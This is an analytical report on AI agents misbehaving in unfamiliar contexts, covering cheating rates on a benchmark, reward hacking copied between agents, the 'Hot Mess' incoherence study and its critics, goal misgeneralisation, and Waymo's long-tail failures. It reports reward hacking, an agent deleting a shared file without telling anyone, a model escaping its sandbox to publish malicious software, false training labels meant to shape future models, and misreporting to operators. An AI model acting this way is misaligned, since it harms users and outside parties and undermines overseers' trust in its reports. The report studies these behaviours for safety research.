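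In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share, which is much closer to everyday work than blackmailing an executive. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

Because the score is an average over 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% (uncertainty range 1.2% to 7.8%) could therefore come almost entirely from one scenario, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16. The difference between these two models is far too large to be chance, but the order of the models near the top means little.

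Developers can apparently reduce cheating a lot between releases. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. These drops suggest that cheating is not an unavoidable result of giving agents unfamiliar work.

But we can't tell from the rates whether varied training caused the improvement, because the models also differ in size, in the text they first learned from, and in how thoroughly their developers removed cheating from training. A more capable model may cheat less because it can do the job honestly more often. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this prevents outsiders from judging which scenarios resemble a given model's training. The company pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

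A low rate of cheating may also depend on the agent working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated by themselves usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% copied it when the record showed that it had been accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

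Vaid changed the context and kept the model the same, so differences in training can't explain the result. Agents may have taken the accepted cheat as a sign that cheating was allowed, in which case the result partly reflects a misunderstanding of the rules. That explanation is less convincing for the 34% that cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt. Someone choosing a model to work in a team shouldn't rely on how it behaved when working alone.

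### A test that could settle the question

To test whether variety closes the gap, researchers would have to decide in advance which kinds of context to leave out of training, such as runs longer than an hour, notes from earlier sessions, or instructions from agents with no authority. They could then train several copies of one pretrained model on increasing numbers of environments, none of which contain those kinds of context. Leaving out individual tasks would not be enough, because a new long coding job is still familiar to an agent that has practised on thousands of others.

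They would then compare each copy's conduct in the excluded contexts with its conduct in familiar ones, using tasks with the same difficulty and the same temptation. If n is the number of training environments, the gap is

G(n) = f_excluded(n) − f_familiar(n)

where f is the failure rate. If variety is enough, G should shrink towards zero as n grows. If the critics are right, the failure rate in familiar contexts will fall while G stays large. The 849 models that Szot and colleagues trained show that such a design is practical for skill with tools, and a first study of conduct could also use small models.

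The researchers would need a reliable way to count failures. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that both human inspectors and AI judges can miss reward hacking. Efroni therefore plants loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The same method could work for other misconduct. For example, researchers could plant fake credentials that an agent has no permission to use.

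Such studies would also need about 2,300 runs of each kind to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate by the usual statistical standards. Collecting that many is easy with ten-minute tasks but very expensive with ten-hour tasks, for much the same reason that training on long runs is expensive.

One experiment would not settle the forecast that training coverage will stay thin, because the forecast concerns future models and uses. Someone would have to repeat the comparison over several generations of models. Developers won't want to keep leaving out of training the contexts that customers use every day, so an outside group could instead choose new kinds of context before each release and keep them secret until testing was over. The developer would then disclose how often each kind had appeared in training, so that outsiders could tell whether the model had generalised or had already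 practised on that kind.

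## Coherent goal pursuit or disorder

The critics' fourth premise is that some of the agents' misbehaviour in unfamiliar contexts is coherent goal pursuit. The alternative is incoherent failure, in which the errors vary from run to run and don't consistently promote any particular outcome. Counting failures would show how often agents misbehave in these contexts, but would not distinguish between the two explanations.

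An agent can pursue a goal coherently without having a goal of its own. It may do the task its user set while ignoring the limits on how to do it, which we can call overreach. An agent has a goal of its own only if it steers toward something nobody asked for, such as its own survival.

### Marks that tell them apart

Researchers can't yet read an agent's aims reliably from its internal activity, so they have to test its behaviour.

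| Test | Disorder | Overreach | An aim of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the situation | Errors lead to different results | Runs keep working toward the assigned task | Runs keep working toward the same unrequested outcome |
| Block its route | It stops, repeats itself or does something unrelated | It looks for another route to the task | It looks for another route to its own outcome |
| Change the task or setting | Errors change unpredictably | Its efforts follow the new task | It still pursues the old outcome |
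| Tell it the facts | It may or may not stop | It usually stops once the limit is unmistakable | It continues, or stops only while someone is watching |

No single sign settles whether an agent is pursuing a coherent goal or behaving erratically. Repetition doesn't prove a goal, since a calculator with a faulty key gives the same wrong answer every time. Variation doesn't rule one out either, because a perfectly coherent model may answer differently on different runs if the question is ambiguous or it has no preference, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. For example, researchers have inferred models' preferences between nations by making them choose whose citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

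An agent that has lost a rule in compaction can also appear to be ignoring it. Chen's method of putting the rule back and rerunning the agent can show whether the agent lost the rule or ignored it.

### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models that fail are consistently wrong or merely erratic. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

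ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right answer. Variance is how much the individual attempts scatter around that average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance, summed over all the questions:

error-incoherence = Σ VARIANCE / Σ ERROR

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent part.

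For coding tasks, an attempt scores 1 on each automated test it passes and 0 on each it fails. If a share y of attempts pass a test, the error on that test is 1 − y, the squared bias is (1 − y)² and the variance is y(1 − y). The table gives invented results for three agents that each attempt a task ten times, averaged over the task's two tests.

| Agent | Passes on test 1 | Passes on test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
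|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Agents A and B fail equally often, but A always breaks the same feature, as an agent that misunderstood its task might. C fails least often but has the highest error-incoherence because its few failures are scattered.

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions from the science benchmark GPQA and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. They also fixed software bugs from SWE-bench and answered safety questions, such as how they would react to being disconnected.

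Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Harder questions take longer, so to control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence, except in Sonnet 4.

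The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy MMLU questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Larger Gemma 3 models were also less consistent on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models were not.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, and the larger ones reduced bias much faster than variance. They seem to have learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

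The paper also includes an earlier survey in which one small group ranked 60 AI models, people, other organisms and institutions by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. If they are right, the fourth premise is less likely to hold as runs get longer.

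### Problems with the measure

Longer attempts may have had more incoherent errors partly because of the questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would vary more whichever model was answering. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions better than coding, where the same pattern appeared, although a longer attempt to repair code also gives an agent more chances to diverge.

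Graham and colleagues found a more serious problem with the results for model size. In the multiple-choice tests where a model answers with a single letter, the formula puts bias near zero whenever the model's most common answer is right, so nearly all the remaining error counts as variance. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.0, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125.

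A model's score can therefore rise simply because the model becomes more accurate. When Graham and colleagues applied four other measures of inconsistency to the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. This objection applies less to the results for length, because shorter and longer attempts were about equally accurate.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure lumps together at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

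### Whether variance says anything about goals

In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely incoherent by this definition, but it might still be able to pursue a harmful goal. RobertM also objects that a small model may be consistently wrong because it lacks ability, not because it aims at the wrong thing. And a model that hid its aims could look friendly for as long as researchers were measuring it.

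One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Another reply defended the main argument on the grounds that a model whose errors were mostly variance would be safer, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would differ between copies and over time. On this view, scheming would show up as bias, since a scheming model would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted. Hägele and colleagues also revised their blog post to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

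The defence works poorly for rare misbehaviour. Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share m of runs, and we score each run 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. By the squared-error version of the measure, the error is m and the variance is m(1 − m), so

error-incoherence = 1 − m

An agent that stole data in 1% of runs and always sent it to the same address would score 0.99. Its thefts would look like disorder only because they were rare. Researchers would have to examine those runs to see whether the thefts had the same purpose.

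Still, variance can be evidence about goals. A commenter on RobertM's post argued that if a model's skills carried over to new situations but its good aims didn't, it should usually fail in a consistent way, because it would know how to achieve its aim. A model that picked a new aim each day would keep undoing its own work. Scattered failures in a capable model are therefore evidence against a stable wrong aim, but only weak evidence, since even a perfect game player may randomise its moves.

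### A skill aimed at the wrong end

Goal misgeneralisation is the clearest example of consistent failure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the standard definition, from a 2022 study by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in which an agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal". "Out-of-distribution" means in situations unlike those in training.

That study used CoinRun, the game whose coin was always on the right in training. When the researchers put coins in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently but ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by collecting the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this with misspecification, where the training target itself is wrong. In its example, feedback made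 AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at finding right answers.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes two similar experiments. In one, an agent that had always found cheese in the upper-right corner of a maze kept going there after the cheese had moved. In the other, an agent trained where keys were scarcer than chests collected every key it could, even when it needed only half of them.

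These experiments also suggest an answer to RobertM's objection about ability. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores an agent on both the intended goal and a suspected wrong goal that the researchers never reward in training. An agent that does badly on both may simply be incompetent, but one that does badly on the intended goal and well on the wrong one is capable and pursuing the wrong goal.

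CoinRun agents are much simpler than language models, which can read instructions and notes. The closest recent cases with language models are less clear-cut. In tests by Liang and colleagues, agents applied a permission from a small chore too broadly, then skilfully made large payments. But the overbroad rule was in a note, so deleting the note would remove it.

At the end of a run, Arike and colleagues asked their stock-trading agents what their goal was, and some no longer gave the original one. In the runs that only switched goals, these agents almost always described a blend of the old and new goals. Only GPT-4o mini ever named the competing goal alone. This looks more like two instructions mixing in the context than like the fixed habit of the CoinRun agent. An agent's stated goal may also be a poor guide to what it does.

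Researchers also study wrong aims by deliberately training models to have them, but these models may be poor examples of coherent goal pursuit. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. If a share p_k of the answers takes position k, the spread is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

and e^H is the effective number of positions. An even split between two positions gives 2. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06, while a model trained to write insecure code had about 2.4. When the researchers asked that model who it was, its 20 answers described five incompatible identities. Another model, which earlier researchers had reported as taking on the persona of Hitler, was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?"

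Graham and colleagues used chat questions without tools, and they acknowledge that their choice of questions may favour ordinary models. The results still suggest that frequent alarming answers from a specially trained model are weak evidence that it has a stable aim.

### The marks applied to three cases

**A café's purchases.** Mona's orders for the café in Stockholm fit disorder better than coherent goal pursuit. The gloves, napkins and eggs served no common goal, and they wasted the budget Mona was supposed to manage. Mona did work around one obstacle by suggesting a way to cook the eggs without a stove, but a single sign of goal pursuit proves little on its own. Nobody has rerun the café from the same starting point, so we can't tell whether another copy of Mona would have made the same purchases.

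Claude Mythos 5's actions in its hacking exercise are consistent with overreach. It needed an email address to publish its malicious software, so it tried many providers, looked for a phone number it could register with, and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Eventually it found a free disposable email service that worked. All of this served the exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond it.

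Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox in roughly 45% of reruns, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.55 by the yes-or-no calculation above. In the original run, however, it pursued the same hidden piece of information throughout.

Mythos 5 also abandoned its original approach when a message stated unmistakably that the system was real, but questions had much less effect. When the model admitted that its actions might cause harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down in only 7%.

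One result is harder to explain as simple overreach. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note, and 13% otherwise. This could mean that the model tells operators less than it would otherwise acknowledge, but the difference doesn't show that the model had another goal.

The internal research model's behavior is better evidence against a hidden aim, because the model readily quit once it could do so without penalty. An agent that wanted access to other people's systems for its own purposes would have had a reason to continue.

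Anthropic's transcript-labelling test comes closest to showing a model pursuing an aim of its own. Claude Mythos Preview gave false labels far more often when truthful ones would train future models not to refuse than when truthful ones would train them to refuse. Confusion about the transcripts can't explain that difference, because only the stated use of the labels changed. The model seems to have chosen its labels partly for their effect on other models, which was not its task.

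The model's refusals to answer under the stricter definition of compliance might have been an honest way to avoid the task, or another way to keep a truthful label out of training. The test was a simulation, and the model was probably defending a value it had learned from its developer. The result is still evidence for the fourth premise. It came from a short judging task, so coherent pursuit of an unrequested outcome doesn't require a long run.

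### Agents that run far beyond their trained length

People who discuss AI safety online disagree about what would happen if an agent ran for many times longer than any run in its training. One view is that it would be more likely to depart from its instructions, but might just as easily become incoherent. On this view, models mostly try to complete whatever instruction they have, and don't look for extra tasks or persuade users to provide them, as an agent that valued finishing tasks for its own sake might.

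Another participant replied that in tests, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown preferences that extended beyond the current run and couldn't be fully explained by confusion or obedience. Training on tasks that last for weeks might strengthen such preferences, since doing those tasks well requires planning ahead.

The evidence from long runs doesn't settle this question. OpenAI's persistent model remembered instructions less well on long runs but kept working towards its tasks, and the best recent models have kept simulated vending businesses running for a year. At the lengths tested so far, capable agents seem more likely to overreach than to become incoherent. Because of compaction, they also rarely run in one unbroken context.

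### Harm and remedies

An agent can do serious harm without any stable goal. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* writes that people often sabotage themselves yet still control what happens to gorillas. An agent that overreaches while doing what its user wanted can harm outsiders, and one with its own aim can also work against its user.

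Taking a majority vote among several copies of an agent can reduce errors caused by disorder. If three copies each choose wrongly 10% of the time, independently, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But voting would not help if the agent consistently chose the wrong action. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They warn that averaging is often impractical for agents, because they can't undo an action and try again. An operator could still ask several copies to propose an action before any of them carries it out.

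Overreach calls for clearer limits, a way to abandon the task without penalty, and training that doesn't reward success at any cost. Hägele and colleagues' own framework shows why training matters here. They split bias into

BIAS = BIAS_MESA + BIAS_SPEC

where BIAS_MESA is the gap between the model's behaviour and its training target, and BIAS_SPEC is the gap between that target and what the developers intended. They think their tasks had little of the latter, but expect it to dominate where developers specify the target badly. Since some real training environments reward the wrong behaviour, we should expect some consistent failures even if the Hot Mess results are right.

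An agent with its own aim might follow a clearer rule only where someone could check. In the labelling test, a developer could give the judge less reason to lie by not telling it how the labels will be used. More generally, developers can train agents in situations where the intended goal and a likely substitute lead to different actions, and have independent monitors check whether the agent is pursuing a different goal.

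A grader can approve each step an agent takes and still miss that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Syed and colleagues note that models that score each step of another model's reasoning have been tested mainly in mathematics, and that this evidence doesn't show they can detect a wrong objective over a long run. In CoinRun, a grader that checked only whether each jump cleared its obstacle would have approved nearly every move the agent made on its way past the coin.

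## What self-driving fleets show about rare situations

Driverless taxis faced rare situations before language-model agents did. Like those agents, the taxis' software learns from a limited sample of the world and then works with little supervision. US regulators publish many of its failures. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the fullest public record.

### The long tail

Once a car handles ordinary traffic well, much of the remaining risk comes from unusual events, such as a sofa in the road or a flooded underpass. Engineers call this large variety of rare events the long tail.

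Suppose a car meets each of 100 kinds of surprise once per million miles, and each of another 100,000 kinds once per billion miles. Both groups then produce one surprise per 10,000 miles:

100 × 1/1,000,000 = 100,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/10,000

Engineers who fix all 100 common kinds of surprise halve the number of surprises. If they then fix 1,000 of the rare kinds, they remove only 1% of the remaining surprises.

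Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if surprises have a heavy tail, developers may never reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures one at a time as they appear. The argument is weaker if one fix covers many kinds of surprise. For example, a car that brakes for any large object doesn't need to have encountered a sofa before. Koopman agrees that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help.

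A larger fleet also encounters rare events more often, as *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* (Squair, 2018) notes in summarising Koopman's view. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to GlobalSpec, so any one developer would probably never have encountered an event that happens once in 10 million miles. Waymo's driverless total rose from just over 220 million miles in March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) to 271.3 million in June, so its fleet would have encountered the same event about five times in those three months.

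### How many miles would prove safety

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate is p deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below the human one, a developer needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

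n = −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A single death during testing would raise the number of miles required. Kalra and Paddock found that some safety claims would take hundreds of billions of miles to support, and concluded that test driving alone could not show the cars were safe before the public used them.

Waymo's fleet has now driven almost exactly the distance the formula gives, but this doesn't complete the proof. The calculation assumes that nobody dies and that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software and adding cities.

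Testing for more common harms takes far fewer miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, says that developers have other evidence of safety before a car goes on the road. It is more realistic to ask how much the miles add to that earlier confidence, though strong claims are still hard to prove.

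### When the traffic lights went out

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's cars stopped in the street. City officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

The cars had encountered dark traffic lights before. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat one as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

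An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute. On a normal day 10 requests arrive per minute, and cars get quick replies. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 40 requests a minute. A request made t minutes into the power cut then waits

(60 − 20)t / 20 = 2t minutes

so after half an hour a car would wait an hour for an answer. Each car is behaving just as it would at a single broken light. The procedure fails because so many cars need the same help at once.

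Waiting cars can then create more work. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and at least once emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

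Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In the power cut, a car's chance of getting stuck depended on how many other cars were in the same situation, so a test of one car at one dark traffic light would have missed the problem. The formula for overall failure, F = Σ p_deploy(c) f(c), doesn't account for this dependence because it gives each kind of context a fixed failure rate.

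During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also began revising its emergency plans and the confirmation rules it had set when its fleet was smaller. Fewer confirmation requests should prevent a repeat of the backlog, but they also mean that people check fewer of the cars' decisions.

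Agents could have the same problem. If a widely used online service failed, thousands of copies of one model might hit the same error within a minute, and all the copies told to ask a person for help would do so at once.

### Recalls for buses, floods and roadworks

A December 2025 recall involved a much more ordinary situation than a blackout, a stopped school bus. US drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing, but some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator, traces this to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school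 bus as being in the way and make it drive on.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Police issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions, and Waymo updated the whole fleet by November 17. School buses are common, so lack of practice probably wasn't the main cause. Two reasonable aims conflicted after a change elsewhere in the software. The fault appeared only with the new release, so it hadn't shown up in millions of earlier miles. Changing an agent's model or scaffold can make its past record outdated in the same way.

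Floods are a better example of the long tail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that would slow down when they detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, but might not stop. Waymo had no permanent fix when it announced the recall. In the meantime, according to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Waymo could therefore keep its cars away from many floods before the cars had learned to handle them.

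Failures at roadworks have been harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in which cars entered freeway construction zones. One happened on April 11 and five on April 19, when cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. The other seven happened on May 18, when cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In some cases the software had not recognised the construction zone, and in others it had prioritised avoiding other hazards. Twelve of the 13 events fell on two days. The cars' failures are not independent, because cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure.

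Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated the software in June and resumed freeway trips on June 25. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. The day after the last one, a car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets.

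The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. Waymo issued a second recall the same day for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault it had already fixed.

The 11 closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but they show that a developer can train for a named situation and still not cover it. "Freeway construction" includes closed ramps, cones in the next lane and many other layouts. The public documents don't show whether the autumn closures differed from those in spring or whether the June fix was inadequate. Koopman's argument fits the first explanation better.

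### Safer than human drivers on city streets

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars have a much better crash record than human drivers. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over its 271.3 million driverless miles, which works out at about three crashes where average human drivers would have had 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These figures include crashes that were other drivers' fault.

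The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same cities. Waymo adjusts them to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. When comparing all injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that people don't report. The company acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. The human figures exclude freeways, where the construction incidents happened.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, supports the general finding. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate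 was 4% higher than the human rate.

Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that lower net harm is only a starting point for judging safety. For example, a fleet could halve injuries overall while increasing the danger to children getting off school buses.

Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they handle badly, yet they seriously hurt far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on city streets. A system with little training on rare situations isn't necessarily dangerous overall, because avoiding common mistakes, such as those of drunk or distracted drivers, can prevent more harm than rare mistakes cause.

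Developers can also test some rare events without waiting for them to happen on the road. Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulators, scenario tests and pilot studies to road testing, and Waymo uses simulation to practise events that its cars rarely encounter. Engineers can simulate a flood without hurting anyone and repeat it with deeper water or a faster car. But they have to think of the situation first. To predict the backlog in San Francisco, they would have had to simulate the whole fleet and the people answering its requests, as well as the dark traffic lights.

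### How far the comparison with agents goes

Waymo achieved its record with protections that most agents have only in part.

| Protection | Waymo's cars | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| A single task | They drive passengers | The same model may write code, send emails and buy stock |
| Known surroundings | They drive in mapped areas | Operators can limit tools and accounts, but often don't |
| Gradual expansion | Waymo adds cities and road types in stages | A new model can reach most customers within days |
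| Remote help | Staff answer requests from cars | A user may answer, but nobody may be watching an overnight run |
| A safe stop | A car can pull over | An agent can usually pause, but may leave work half done |
| Mandatory reports | Companies must report crashes to NHTSA | Few failures have to be reported to anyone |

Waymo expanded gradually, which gave it time to find problems while its fleet was small. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo still uses closed-course trials and phased road tests when it expands. By contrast, automated review replaced step-by-step approval as the default in most of Anthropic's apps within a few months.

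In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of the long tail, but wants companies to take its effectiveness more seriously. Remote assistance works only if the system detects that it needs help and someone can give it in time. Cars sent more requests than staff could answer during the power cut, while some cars in the construction zones hadn't detected that anything was wrong. The problem with coding agents seems closer to the second, since Claude Code rarely stopped to ask a question in the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected.

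Stopping is often safer for an agent than for a car. A robotaxi that stops in the road can block a fire engine, while a coding agent that pauses overnight usually just finishes late. But the agent must be willing and able to stop, and in one of Anthropic's hacking incidents the quit command didn't work.

Crash reports reach regulators quickly. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. But companies must report crashes and not the miles they drove, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage. For AI agents, outsiders usually know neither the number of failures nor the number of runs. Many agent failures, such as a false claim that the work is finished, are also harder to notice than a crash.

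Evidence is easier to collect for agents than for self-driving cars. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, a developer would need about 3 million runs without serious harm to be 95% confident that an agent does something seriously harmful in fewer than one run in a million. That is practical for a large developer if the runs are short. The runs would have to resemble real use, and the developer would have to restart the count with each new model.

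Developers can also replay an agent's failures easily, as Anthropic did with its hacking incidents. Waymo can replay a car's sensor recordings, but once the car acts differently, engineers have to simulate how every nearby driver and pedestrian would have responded. An agent's context is mostly text, so a developer can reproduce exactly what the agent saw when it made its decision and test every new model on it before release. The developer may still have to simulate later tool results, which is easy for a file system and much harder for a customer or another company's agent.
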